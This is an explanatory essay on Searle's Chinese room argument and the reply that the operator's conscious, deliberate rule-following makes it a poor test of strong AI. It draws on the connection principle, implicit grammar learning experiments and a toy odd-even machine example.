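# The Chinese Room and the Operator's Conscious Involvement with the Rules

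## The Chinese room and the prediction it tests

The Chinese room is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published it in 1980 to show that a computer cannot come to understand a language merely by running a program. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese following English instructions to carry out by hand every step of a program that answers questions in Chinese. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person still understands no Chinese. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* ranks this among the best-known arguments against machine thought and judges the long debate over it inconclusive. Part of that debate concerns whether it matters that the person in the room reads the rules and knowingly obeys them.

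### The room and its operator

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) focused on the story-understanding programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues were writing at Yale. Such a program takes in a short story and answers questions about it, including questions whose answers the story doesn't state. For example, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Any reader asked whether he ate the hamburger will answer no. Schank's program could give such answers because it contained a "script", a representation of what people generally know about restaurants. Searle chose Schank's work because he knew it best, and he thought the same argument would apply to any computer simulation of a mental ability.

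Searle then asks what would happen if he did the program's work himself. He imagines being locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing, which looks to him like meaningless squiggles; he is not even confident that he could tell it from Japanese. He then receives a second batch of Chinese with rules in English for correlating it with the first. A third batch follows, with more English rules for handing back certain characters in response to others. The rules identify every character by its shape alone, which is all Searle means when he calls the symbols "formal". Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch the script, the second the story, the third the questions, his responses the answers, and the English rules the program.

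Searle also has the same man read stories in English and answer questions about them in English. To a reader outside the room, both sets of answers seem as good as a native speaker's. But the man answers the English questions by understanding the stories, and the Chinese ones by matching shapes.

In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) gave readers of *Scientific American* a simpler version, with baskets of symbols and a single rule book. A typical rule has the operator (the person in the room) take a sign from the first basket and put it next to a sign from the second. Someone outside passes in a question about his favourite colour. He follows the rules and passes out the reply that his favourite is blue but he also likes green a lot, without knowing that either message mentions colours.

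Searle expected critics to object that understanding comes in degrees and kinds, and he agreed that it does. He wrote that he understands stories in English, French ones less well, German ones even less well, and Chinese ones not at all. His argument depends only on the clear cases, English and Chinese. He concludes that the operator understands no Chinese because he is sure that, in the operator's position, he would report understanding none. Much of the argument's force comes from the fact that any reader can repeat the exercise with a language he does not know. But because the evidence is a self-report, it can show only what the operator knows about himself.

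In his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", Alan Turing, one of the founders of the theory of computing, described an earlier version of the human operator, who runs a "paper machine" for playing chess. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains, a paper machine is a series of simple steps like those of a computer program, but written in ordinary language and carried out by a person. The operator of the chess machine need not know how to play chess, or even that chess is involved, and a string such as "N–QB7" may mean nothing to him. Turing had used this arrangement during the war, when he wrote instructions in English for the human "computers" who worked on German ciphers and did not need to know what their calculations were for.

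Turing was optimistic about intelligent machines, and Searle used the same kind of operator to argue against that optimism. But the chess case already raises the questions that have followed the Chinese room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether someone who memorises the chess program and works through it in his head now knows how to play chess, and whether a person's conscious states affect the answer.

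### Strong and weak AI

Searle's target was the view he called "strong AI", which he distinguished from "weak AI". On the weak view, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind. It helps psychologists state and test their hypotheses more rigorously, much as it helps meteorologists study the weather. Searle had no objection to that. On the strong view, a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states, just as people do. The distinction concerns whether running a program amounts to having a mind, and a system could be very capable whether or not it has one.

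Searle divides strong AI into two claims, first that the machine understands the story, and second that the machine and its program explain how humans understand stories. He thinks the room refutes the first claim outright, because he has the program and the right inputs and outputs but understands nothing. He is more guarded about the second. A defender of strong AI may propose that when Searle understands a story in English, he is also manipulating formal symbols, only more of them. Searle finds this incredible and says nobody has given the slightest reason to believe it, but he admits that he has not demonstrated that it is false. This admission matters for the reply examined below, because the proposal describes a person in whom a program runs without his noticing it.

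Searle denied that anything understands *solely* because it runs a program. He accepted that machines can think, since he counted brains as machines. He also accepted that brains run programs. On his account, a human being instantiates any number of computer programs, in the sense that he can correctly be described as running them.

In the 1990 article, Searle insists that defenders of strong AI hold that a computer with the right program must be thinking, not merely that it might be. They hold the same of any system that implements the right program with the right inputs and outputs, whether it is built from silicon, beer cans or toilet paper. The experiment can therefore use a human being, because if the hardware makes no difference, a man with a rule book should serve as well as anything else.

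### The argument in three lines

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes the reasoning in what it calls the narrow argument. A "program for Chinese" is a program for conversing fluently in Chinese, and a "computing system" is anything, human or not, that can run a program. The argument goes as follows.

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to any computing system that runs it.
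2. I could run that program without coming to understand Chinese as a result.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The "I" is the operator. He has to begin with no Chinese, because a native speaker who took the job would understand the questions for reasons that have nothing to do with the rule book. The second line must also hold for every program that a defender of strong AI might propose. The first line asserts only that some program or other does the trick, so if the operator's ignorance were peculiar to Schank's restaurant program, the defender could answer that the right program is still to be written. Searle closes off that answer by allowing any formal program you like. With this in place the logic is simple. The first line contains a generalisation about everything that runs the program, the operator is something that runs it, and a single exception defeats the generalisation. (The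 word "could" makes the exception a merely possible one, which is why some philosophers have recast the argument in modal logic.)

Searle himself presents the room as a test of a prediction of strong AI. One way to test any theory of the mind, he writes, is to ask what it would be like if one's own mind worked on the principles that the theory says all minds work on. He also praises strong AI for being precise and well defined, and complains that if its defenders loosened it to cover whatever artificially produces cognition, he would have no "testable hypothesis" to attack. *AI prediction case study 3*, which discusses the argument as a forecast about AI, says that the room does the same job as the computer, so if strong AI is true, the room should show understanding if and only if the computer does.

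Searle later built a more general argument around the same example. He reasons that programs are formal, or purely syntactic, while minds have contents, or semantics. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics, so no program is enough for a mind. On the usual reading, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the room supports the premise about syntax and semantics. A fault in the test would therefore damage both arguments, though not equally. The three-line argument would lose its second premise, or its conclusion would no longer follow. The general argument would lose an illustration it relies on heavily, but Searle could still defend the premise on other grounds, and in 1990 he said that at one level it is true by definition.

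### Two gaps in the test

This kind of test works only if the theory actually makes the prediction about the case being tested. Here, that is open to doubt in two places.

The subject of the argument changes from the *system* that runs the program, which is supposed to understand, to the *operator*, who does not. The inference is sound only if these are the same thing, and defenders of strong AI had not been clear about which thing they expected to understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a 1978 paper by Schank credits the computer with understanding in its title and the program in its text. The equivalence in *AI prediction case study 3* is unclear in the same way, since it yields a prediction about the room, but the only report from the room is the operator's.

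The best-known objection to Searle is the systems reply, according to which the operator is only one part of a larger system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols. His role in it is roughly that of a central processing unit in a computer. Defenders of the reply grant that he understands no Chinese, but they hold that the whole system does and that proponents of strong AI never claimed more than this. Searle answered that the operator could memorise the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the virtual mind reply instead attribute the understanding to a separate mind that the running program creates.

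The other doubt is about what counts as running the program. The second line of the argument assumes that the operator runs, or in philosophers' terms *implements*, whatever program strong AI requires. Sprevak (2007), in *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability*, argues that Searle is not entitled to assume this. According to Sprevak, Searle relies on the Church–Turing thesis (roughly, that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could work out by following a definite procedure) to guarantee that the room can run any program. Sprevak argues that the thesis does not guarantee this and that the room cannot run every program. If he is right, someone could accept everything that happens in the room and still believe that understanding consists in running a program.

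*Demolishing Searle's Chinese Room*, a short polemical note, presents a cruder version of the worry. If the rule book is taken out of the room, the operator is unchanged, but the room stops producing sensible answers in Chinese. A computer running the program therefore has the program, which the operator alone lacks. This is a fair objection to the original set-up, but it does not apply to the version in which the operator has memorized the rules, so the note needs a separate objection to that version.

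Unlike these two points, the next depends on the operator being conscious of what he does. It concerns the meaning of "follow". The operator follows the rules in the everyday sense. He reads an English sentence, understands it, looks for the shape it describes and does what it says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks in passing that a computer only "follows" its program in some sense. It does not need to understand English, or anything else, to do so. One common objection that Searle listed in 1990 is that the operator only thinks he is running the program, because a process no longer counts as implementing a program once a conscious agent goes through the steps.

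A critic of Searle can make a more modest claim about the operator's level of involvement, meaning how aware he is of the rules and how deliberately he applies them. According to the levels-of-involvement reply, strong AI makes different predictions about an operator who consciously looks up and follows the rules and a person whose brain runs the same rules unconsciously. The operator's failure to understand Chinese would then not test the prediction about the second person.

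The word "any" in the first line of the argument creates a difficulty for this reply. If the right program gives understanding to any system that runs it, then the man reading the rule book should understand too, and a defender of the reply has to explain why he does not.

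## Conscious and unconscious ways of following rules

A defender of the levels-of-involvement reply must explain what changes when a person stops being aware of the rules, and why that matters. This requires a fuller account of rule-following than the Chinese room provides. Much of the relevant work comes from disputes about grammar and vision, where some scientists attribute what people do to rules that nobody can state. Searle took part in those disputes and denied that many of the supposed rules exist.

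### Following and conforming

Any action conforms to many rules that play no part in it. Yamada (2010) explains in *Rule Following* that a person who does something conforms to every rule that requires it under some condition that happens to hold at the time. If she scratches her nose on a wet Tuesday, she conforms to the rule "Scratch your nose on wet Tuesdays", even if she has never heard of it. To follow a rule, she has to act as she does because of what the rule requires. According to Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following I*, a rule seems both to guide the person following it and to set a standard that she can fail to meet. Philosophers disagree about how a rule could do both, but the difference between following a rule and merely conforming to it doesn't depend on the answer.

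Searle (1997), in *The Explanation of Cognition*, uses the terms "rule-guided" and "rule-described" for the same contrast. A stone that falls off a cliff conforms to the law relating distance to time, but the law only describes the fall. A driver in Britain keeps left because he is following the rule, so the content of the rule is among the causes of what he does.

An observer often can't tell from behaviour alone which rule a person is following. A driver in a British car who keeps to the left also keeps the steering wheel nearest to the centre line, so two different rules predict the same driving. Searle says that he follows the rule about the left and not the one about the steering wheel. The rules differ in what he calls "aspectual shape", meaning that each rule, like a belief or a desire, presents its subject in one way and not in another. Similarly, when the operator in the Chinese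 room passes out the message about his favourite colour, his action fits both the rule "return this shape for that one" and the rule "tell them that you like blue best", but he follows only the rule about shapes.

Searle lists eight features of ordinary rule-following. The content of the rule helps to cause the behaviour, and does so under a particular aspectual shape. The rule sets the standard by which the agent succeeds or fails. The agent is conscious of the rule or could become conscious of it, and the rule contains only concepts he has. He can choose to break it. He interprets it in light of other considerations, as a driver does when he swings out round a parked car. Finally, the rule works in real time, so applying it takes as long as its causal effect.

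The operator with the rule book has all eight features. He understands the English instructions, can make mistakes in following them and could refuse to continue. According to Searle, explanations of the mind by unconscious computation clearly have only two of the eight, the causal role and the aspectual shape, and he doubts that these could exist without the other six. A critic could answer that Searle has described deliberate rule-following, so it is unsurprising that unconscious processes don't resemble it. The list still gives a definite meaning to the claim that the operator follows the program and a computer doesn't.

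### The person and the parts of the brain

A statement about what a person does can easily turn into one about what his brain does. Searle's example is his dog Ludwig, who is good at catching tennis balls that bounce off a wall. A cognitive scientist might say that Ludwig unconsciously follows a rule that relates the ball's angle, speed and elasticity to where he should put his mouth. But Ludwig has no concept of elasticity, so if anything does the calculation, it must be some part of his brain.

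Searle thinks this proposal commits the homunculus fallacy, the mistake of explaining what an agent does by putting a smaller agent inside its head. He compares it with long division. The procedure alone doesn't explain how a person gets the answer, because the person must also have mastered it and follow its steps intentionally. If Ludwig's brain calculated in that way, something in it would have to have mastered the mathematics.

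This is a good objection to the claim that a part of the brain literally follows rules. It is weaker against the claim that the part merely passes through the states that the rules specify, since a pocket calculator does as much without having mastered arithmetic. (Searle answers that a calculator calculates only relative to the people who use it, which raises the separate question of what it takes to run a program.)

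The phrase "the rules run unconsciously in him" can mean either that the person follows rules he isn't thinking about, or that some of his neurons go through a sequence that matches the rules. The second claim implies nothing about what the person knows or is trying to do.

### Five levels of involvement

These distinctions make it possible to grade the ways the operator might carry out the rules for Chinese. The table lists a name for each level.

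| Level | How the rules operate | Awareness of the rules | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The operator looks up each rule in the book and obeys it | Full | Very low: he sees and handles the shapes, but they tell him nothing about the world |
| Recall | He brings a memorised rule to mind and applies it deliberately | Full | Very low |
| Practised | After long practice he produces the right symbol without thinking of the rule | He could call the rule to mind | Very low |
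| Isolated | The rules run unnoticed in his brain, cut off from his other beliefs | None | Very low |
| Integrated | The rules run unnoticed in his brain and connect with his perception, memory and action | None | High |

The move from Reading to Recall removes the book but changes little else. It matches Searle's answer to the systems reply, in which the operator memorises everything. The operator still attends to the symbols as objects. Gozzano (1995) points out in *Consciousness and Understanding in the Chinese Room* that he may notice he is handling the same symbol as yesterday without knowing what it means.

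Searle describes something like the Practised level. A visitor who stays in England long enough gets used to driving on the left and no longer has to think of the rule. Searle finds it natural to say that the visitor is still following the rule, because he could think about it whenever he liked. Searle distinguishes this inattention from unconsciousness. In 1990 the philosopher Ned Block raised the case of a driver who reaches his office on "automatic pilot" and remembers nothing of the trip. Searle replied that such a driver is still conscious of the road at the edge of his attention, and would crash if he were totally unconscious of it. A practised operator would likewise be conscious of the Chinese symbols in front of him, even while thinking about something else.

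The Isolated and Integrated levels differ in *integration*, how far the processing of the Chinese symbols connects with the operator's own perception, memory, beliefs and action. Suppose someone passes in a note in Chinese saying that the building is on fire. At the Isolated level, the operator's brain produces a suitable reply in Chinese, perhaps thanking the writer, but he stays in his chair. At the Integrated level, he gets up and leaves. He might also see smoke and find that he has written the Chinese word for it, whereas the isolated operator can only turn Chinese messages into Chinese replies.

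Integration comes in degrees, and a process can affect a person's thinking even if he cannot report it. Block describes an experiment, published by James Lackner and Merrill Garrett in 1973, in which subjects heard a different programme in each ear and attended to only one. They could report only superficial features of the other programme, such as whether the voice was a man's or a woman's. Yet what it said influenced how they understood ambiguous sentences in the programme they were attending to. Block concludes that a mental state that is hard to use in reasoning or to report can still readily affect other parts of the mind, and so have an important effect on what a person thinks and does.

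The Integrated operator therefore differs from the Reading operator in two ways. He is no longer aware of the rules, and their results reach the rest of his mind. If he understood Chinese, the integration might be the reason, and his lack of awareness might be irrelevant. The Isolated level helps to separate the two because it removes awareness while leaving integration as low as before. It would also help to consider someone who knowingly applies rules whose results are well integrated, a combination the table leaves out. An adult who orders dinner in German while consciously working out the case endings comes close. Her attention to the grammar doesn't prevent her from knowing what she is ordering.

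### Searle's connection principle

Searle would object to the way the table describes the two unconscious levels. He gave his reasons in a 1990 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* and at greater length in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He accepts that there are unconscious mental states. He thinks a man in a dreamless sleep literally still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado. He also accepts that people can obey instructions unconsciously. In his example, a hypnotist tells a man to crawl around on the floor after the trance. The man later does so and explains that he may have lost his watch there. Searle thinks the man is obeying the hypnotist's order without knowing it.

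Searle's argument starts from aspectual shape. A man can want water without wanting H₂O, even though they are the same stuff, because he thinks of it as water. His behaviour doesn't settle which he wants, since looking for water is also looking for H₂O. Searle argues that a description of the man's neurons doesn't settle it either. Even with a perfect brain scanner, a scientist could only infer the desire from what she already knew about how such brain states are connected to such desires.

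This creates a puzzle about the sleeping man. While he is completely unconscious, the only thing going on in his head is neural activity, which as such has no aspectual shape. Yet his belief about Denver must have one, or it would not be that belief. Searle's solution is that the man's brain state can cause a conscious thought with the right aspectual shape, even while he is unconscious, just as a poison is still poisonous when nobody is drinking it.

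From this Searle draws the connection principle, which holds that every unconscious mental state must be accessible to consciousness, at least in principle. Repression or brain damage may keep a particular state from ever becoming conscious, but it must still be the kind of state that could. He calls states that meet this condition "shallow unconscious" and concludes that there are no "deep unconscious" mental states, meaning ones that could not become conscious even in principle.

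Many of the rules in cognitive science would be deep unconscious rules, so Searle has to explain the evidence for them differently. His clearest case is the reflex that moves a driver's eyeballs to keep his view steady when the car bounces along a rough road. Fluid moves in the canals of the inner ear and sets off signals that pass through the brain stem and cerebellum to the eye muscles. Searle finds no rule in this process, although the movements conform to one, since the eyes move by an amount equal and opposite to each movement of the head. The driver can therefore seem to be following that rule unconsciously, and the system even seems to learn, since it adjusts if he puts on magnifying glasses. People describe the movements as having the function of steadying the image because they care about seeing well.

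Searle treats the rules of language in the same way. The linguist Noam Chomsky holds that children learn their first language so easily because they are born with a universal grammar, a set of principles common to all human languages. Searle agrees that children have an innate device for acquiring language and that it limits which languages they can learn, but he denies that it contains rules the child follows. Human beings can see red and blue but not infrared, and nobody explains this by saying that they unconsciously follow the rule "If it is infrared, don't see it."

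The connection principle doesn't change the Practised level in the table, because the operator could still call the rules to mind. Its implications for the Isolated and Integrated levels depend on how the rules got into his brain. If he learned them from the book and later lost all awareness of using them, they might still be shallow unconscious rules, and Searle could say that he follows them. If a surgeon had wired them in so that he could never become conscious of them, there would be no rules for him to follow, only neurons whose activity conformed to the program.

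Even then, the levels-of-involvement reply could hold. Strong AI requires that a system run the right program, and a system may do that without following any rule in Searle's full sense. Searle himself wrote, in his reply to the 1990 commentaries, that even if there are no deep unconscious mental states, it remains an open question whether some brain processes are computational. He had other arguments against the idea that the brain is a computer, but the connection principle alone doesn't rule it out.

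### The case for rules that nobody can state

Chomsky, whom Searle quotes in the 1992 book, answers that scientists should judge unconscious rules as they judge anything else a theory postulates. If the best explanation of how someone uses language includes certain rules, that is reason enough to say the rules help cause what he does, whether or not he can state them. Searle replies that this assumes such rules could exist. A mechanism in the brain could produce the same pattern without representing it. He cites connectionist models, networks of simple connected units, to show how a system might turn meaningful input into meaningful output with no rules in between.

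Chomsky had a similar disagreement with the philosopher W. V. Quine, who distinguished rules that merely fit a speaker's behaviour from rules that guide it. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reviews the exchange and concludes, against the general consensus, that Chomsky never adequately answered Quine's criticisms.

Block's 1990 commentary gives a small example of the evidence for unstated rules. In many dialects of English, the "ng" is hard in "finger" and soft in "singer". Roughly, speakers use the soft sound in words that come from verbs ending in "ng" and the hard sound elsewhere. If someone tells them that "to bling" means to look under tables and asks what to call a person who does it, they say "blinger", with the soft sound. They have never heard the word, so they can't be relying on a memorised list. Block admits that this is only weak evidence for a rule inside the speaker's head, but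 Searle's objection would apply however strong the evidence became. Block's main argument concerns the words "in principle".

Searle imagined a group of people whose brains enter the same state as everyone else's when they want water, but who can never become conscious of the desire. He said the desire is still accessible to them in principle, because the same brain state causes a conscious desire in other people, so something must be blocking it in this group. Block imagines a species, the More Conscious People, who share our brain state for pronouncing "ng" but are conscious of using the rule. By Searle's reasoning, ordinary speakers also have a blockage, and the rule is accessible to them in principle. A similar species can be imagined for any rule in cognitive science, so the connection principle would exclude nothing. To avoid this, Searle would need a way to tell a blocked conscious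 state from one that was never possible.

In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore look for a version of the connection principle that is plausible and also conflicts with cognitive science, and they don't find one. If the principle says only that a creature with no consciousness at all could not have beliefs, cognitive scientists can accept it, because the people they study are conscious. They can also accept that thoughts with the same content as the unconscious ones are sometimes conscious, since linguists consciously think about the principles they attribute to speakers. Even if a pill made all these linguistic principles open to introspection, that would not obviously refute the linguists.

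There is a conflict only if Searle's principle means that each particular unconscious state could itself have been conscious. Fodor and Lepore doubt this, because becoming conscious changes what a state can cause, and a large enough change may produce a different state. For example, people with a word on the tip of their tongue often guess its first letter and number of syllables correctly, which suggests that an unconscious representation of the word is active. Once that representation becomes conscious, it has very different effects. It is unclear whether it is still the same state, and Fodor and Lepore think the question may have no answer. They accept that their objection is technical, but Searle's principle depends on whether the state is the same.

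The word "conscious" is also ambiguous. Block distinguishes states that are available for reasoning and reporting from experiences, which there is something it is like to have. If Searle means availability, a conscious and an unconscious state could be alike in themselves and differ only in their connections, so it is hard to see why an unconscious state should lack aspectual shape. If he means experience, he needs to show that there is nothing it is like for some part of the mind to apply a rule that the person can't report. Searle rejected the first meaning. By consciousness he meant the states of awareness that last from waking until dreamless sleep, and he counted dreams as conscious too.

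Other critics questioned Searle's use of aspectual shape. Dunlop (2000), in *Searle's unconscious mind*, argues that if an unconscious belief has its shape only through the conscious thoughts it could cause, then it lacks that shape while it is unconscious, which is when psychologists want to use it to explain behaviour. In another of the 1990 commentaries, the psychologist Bruce Bridgeman suggested that the brain might add the shape when it retrieves a memory, much as a computer adds margins and paragraphs to a text stored without them. Gillett (1996), in *Searle and the "deep unconscious"*, relies on Ruth Millikan's theory of proper functions, which defines, without mentioning consciousness, what it is for a state to be about something. Hobbs, in *Matter, Levels, and Consciousness*, complains that Searle assumes from the start, without argument, that there is nothing but neurons and conscious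 experience, from which it follows trivially that no rules exist at a level between them.

Together, these objections show that Searle can't simply dismiss the two unconscious levels as impossible, but not that anyone's brain contains rules of the kind Chomsky describes, let alone a program for Chinese.

### Reber's artificial grammars

Psychologists have tested whether people can use rules they can't state. The best-known method comes from Arthur Reber's 1967 paper "Implicit learning of artificial grammars". According to Paul Reber, Batterink and colleagues in *Implicit Learning*, the 1967 paper was the first publication to use the term "implicit learning", and its aim was to create a laboratory analogue of learning a language.

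The experimenter begins with a finite-state grammar, which can be pictured as points joined by arrows, each labelled with a letter. Any route along the arrows from start to finish spells out a grammatical string. Participants memorise some of these strings without being told about the grammar. The experimenter then tells them that the strings followed rules and asks them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. A teaching page from Emory University gives the typical result as 70–80% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants generally can't say what the rules are. Those who look for the rules while studying the strings usually do worse than those who only try to memorise them.

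The 50% baseline is not fully reliable. In *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning*, Rolf Reber and Perruchet collected the scores of untrained groups from 16 experiments and found that they ranged from 45% to 60%. People who have never seen the training strings may still find some test strings more regular than others. Trained participants typically score well above the untrained range, so they do learn something. But because the strings have no meaning, the task can only test whether people use regularities without awareness, and it can't show whether understanding can also occur without awareness.

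Arthur Reber believed that participants acquire an unconscious representation of the grammar itself. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, proposed that participants consciously remember fragments, mainly pairs of neighbouring letters. In their first experiment, some participants studied whole strings and others studied only a list of the letter pairs in those strings. The two groups then judged new strings equally well, although the second group had never seen a complete string.

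Their second experiment used strings of permitted pairs in the wrong places. Someone who had learned the grammar should reject these strings, while someone who had learned only which pairs occur should accept them. Participants judged them extremely badly, though better than chance, which suggests that they relied mostly on pairs but knew a little more. In the third experiment, participants' ability to recognise the permitted pairs seemed enough to explain their scores on a standard test. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, similarly found that the way people judged isolated parts of strings was enough to explain how well they classified whole ones.

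The dispute is again about the difference between following a rule and conforming to it. On most test strings, the grammar and a list of letter pairs lead to the same judgements, so a good score can't show that participants apply the grammar. Similarly, if an operator's brain produced good Chinese without his noticing, his answers would fit the rule book but could come from a different process.

The experiments also show that "unaware" needs a definition. A participant may recognise a permitted pair when he sees it but be unable to list any when asked, so whether he counts as aware depends on whether the test is recognition or unprompted description. The stricter standard is safer for the operator, who clearly belongs at the Isolated or Integrated level only if he could neither state the rules nor recognise them when shown the page.

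## The argument that strong AI predicts different results

According to the levels-of-involvement reply, the operator is right that he understands no Chinese, but strong AI did not predict otherwise. Several of Searle's critics have defended parts of this position, sometimes in support of other conclusions. The computer scientist Patrick Hayes came close to defending all of it in an electronic debate that Hayes, Harnad and colleagues (1992) published as *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind*. The numbered argument below is a reconstruction that combines these parts.

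### The argument step by step

1. Strong AI predicts that a person understands Chinese if his own mental processing is the running of the right program for Chinese.
2. When the operator consciously obeys the rule book, his own mental processing consists in reading English instructions and carrying them out.
3. So strong AI predicts that he understands the instructions, and does not predict that he understands Chinese.
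4. If the rules ran in him unconsciously, as strong AI says the rules for English already do, it would predict that he understands Chinese.
5. The thought experiment reports only on an operator who follows the rules consciously.
6. Therefore it leaves strong AI's prediction unrefuted, in the sense that nothing the operator reports contradicts it.

Searle's own test supports premise 1, since he asks what it would be like if *his* mind worked on the theory's principles. In a 2002 reply quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Haugeland says he thinks Searle has changed the question by the time he memorises the rule book. Searle is then asking what it would be like to consciously implement, in his own mind, the operations that are enough for *another* mind according to the theory. Haugeland concludes that Searle's failure to understand Chinese is irrelevant, because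 Searle is only the implementer.

Searle himself comes close to asserting premise 2. Some of his critics suggested that an operator who has memorised everything contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle answered that the Chinese subsystem is just the part of the English one that manipulates meaningless symbols according to rules in English. He meant this as a point against the systems reply, but it also describes an operator whose mind is occupied with English. In a 1988 discussion, Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, drew a related contrast between the operator, who is a conscious agent, and a computer's central processing unit, which is not.

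The blogger Zinbiel, in *Searle's Inside Man*, describes a way to see what the operator contributes. After the room has discussed a story about burgers in Chinese, someone passes in an English note asking, "Do you know what we've been discussing?" The causes of the answer stay inside the operator's skull until he picks up a pencil. He writes that he hadn't known they were discussing anything, though he suspected a language algorithm, perhaps for Chinese. When the same question arrives in Chinese, Zinbiel traces the answer through two cognitive systems, and the operator's part is non-linguistic and relatively superficial.

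The positive half of step 3 is easy to accept. Searle says that he understands the rules as well as any other native speaker of English, and a defender of strong AI will explain this by saying that a program for English runs in his brain. The negative half doesn't yet follow, because premise 1 gives one condition under which strong AI predicts understanding, and there could be others. To derive it, the defender must add that a program gives a person an understanding of Chinese *only if* running that program is his own mental processing. This addition is part of the reconstruction, and much of the reply's strength depends on whether strong AI includes it.

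*Demolishing Searle's Chinese Room* implies that the important change comes when the operator memorises the program. It argues that an operator with a book can't understand Chinese stories because he doesn't speak Chinese, but that once he has memorised the program he does speak it, and Searle then needs an independent reason to deny that he understands. If this is right, strong AI's prediction should change when the operator memorises the rules, even though he still applies each one deliberately. But Searle does have an independent reason, since the operator still can't say what the Chinese word for hamburger means after memorising the program.

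Hayes provides the main idea behind premise 4. Programmers distinguish interpreting a program from compiling it. An interpreter reads and carries out the instructions one at a time. A compiler translates the program into the machine's own code beforehand, so the machine doesn't have to consult the original instructions. Hayes holds that a man who runs through the rules consciously, finding them tedious and wondering what they are for, isn't implementing the program, so his failure to understand is "of no relevance to our computationalist position". He then imagines that Searle memorises the rules so well that they become "compiled" into his own internal code. Hayes admits that Searle would then be running the program.

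Hayes expects that when someone speaks Chinese to Searle, Searle will fall into a kind of coma while something else takes over his hearing, his attention and his jaw. Hayes thinks the most natural description would be a split personality. He therefore supports the claim that strong AI predicts different results in the conscious and unconscious cases, but not the claim that the operator himself would come to understand Chinese.

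For that, a defender can turn to the proposal Searle attributed to supporters of strong AI, that a person who understands English is doing the same kind of thing as the operator, only more of it. If unconscious symbol manipulation gives Searle his English, enough of it should be able to give him Chinese too. Premise 4 is a reconstruction from this proposal and Hayes's remark about compiling.

Hayes also suggests how an observer could tell the difference. Someone asks a question in Chinese and, while waiting for the answer, asks in English how it's going. The conscious operator, trying to keep track of the rules, might tell the questioner to shut up. The person with the compiled rules might behave like a Chinese speaker who knows no English and ask, in Chinese, what those strange noises are. The questioner could also suggest giving up the rules and going for coffee. The conscious operator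 might agree and abandon the last question, whereas the other might not understand the invitation.

Premise 5 also holds for the several versions of the experiment that Searle devised to meet objections, because in each one somebody still consciously follows English instructions. When critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot that could see and move, Searle put himself inside the robot instead. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from a television camera, and some that he hands out drive the robot's motors, though he doesn't know this. Other critics proposed a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the computer with a man who uses an English program to look up which valves to turn in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He added that the man could do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination,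 without the pipes.

Searle also denies that things with no conscious operator understand, such as the water pipes themselves or a computer made from stones and a roll of toilet paper. But nobody can report on these from the inside. His reason is that they are the wrong kind of stuff, which someone who accepts strong AI has no reason to believe. His most direct answer to premise 4 has a similar weakness. Searle allows that "by some miracle" native Chinese speakers might exactly realise Schank's program, but says the program still wouldn't account for their understanding, because English speakers, water pipes and computers could run it and understand no Chinese. The English speakers he has in mind are operators who have memorised the rules, so their failure to understand Chinese doesn't show what would happen if the rules ran unconsciously.

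A few other writers reach a conclusion like step 6 or identify the assumption it contradicts. *AI prediction case study 3* lists the assumptions that Searle needs, including that the room preserves the relevant properties of the AI's program. On the levels-of-involvement reply, this assumption is false, because a computer runs the program without first having to understand instructions in English. Jerry Fodor, who helped to develop the computational theory of mind, argued in 1991 that Searle's set-up is irrelevant to the claim that strong equivalence to a Chinese speaker's brain is enough for speaking Chinese. (Two systems are strongly equivalent, roughly, if they give the same answers by going through the same steps.) He argued from what it takes to run a program and didn't mention levels of awareness.

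### An odd-even machine

A much smaller program makes the predictions easier to compare. Imagine a machine with two states, "even" and "odd", that starts in "even" and receives the letters A and B one at a time. Each A switches its state, and each B leaves it unchanged. If it receives A, B, A and A, it switches to odd, stays there, returns to even and ends in odd, which is correct because A has occurred three times. If 0 stands for even and 1 for odd, each A adds 1 to the state modulo 2 (so 1 + 1 gives 0), each B adds nothing, and the final state is the number of As modulo 2.

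For this to resemble the Chinese room, the operator must not know what the states mean. He has a card with two squares and a coin on the left one. When he hears an A, he moves the coin to the other square, and when he hears a B, he leaves it alone. After A B A A, the coin is on the right. Nobody has told him that the right-hand square stands for an odd number of As.

Few people would say that such a small machine understands anything, so the example needs a toy version of strong AI. Suppose that, in this version, a person can tell whether A has occurred an odd number of times if his own mental processing consists of running this machine. The defender adds that he can tell *only if* this condition holds. The table applies the toy theory, with this addition, to the five levels of involvement.

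| Level | Location of the state | What the operator can report after A B A A | Prediction about the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The coin on the card | "The coin is on the right" | He understands the card but can't tell whether the number of As is odd |
| Recall | His conscious memory | "I've got to 'right'" | The same |
| Practised | His memory, with no thought of the rule | "Right" | Unclear |
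| Isolated | Neurons cut off from his beliefs | Nothing, though his hand may point to the right-hand square | Unclear |
| Integrated | Neurons connected with his beliefs and speech | "An odd number" | He can tell that the number is odd |

At the Recall level, the operator has taken over the card's job as well as the moves. *Block's Reply*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, describes the same change in the Chinese room. When the program moved the contents of one register to another, the operator used to copy from one piece of scratch paper to another, but now he must copy between their equivalents in his mind. He does the work of the central processing unit and simulates the other components. In the odd-even example, he has to keep the word "right" in mind and change it to "left" when the next A arrives. To do this, he still has to understand the instruction.

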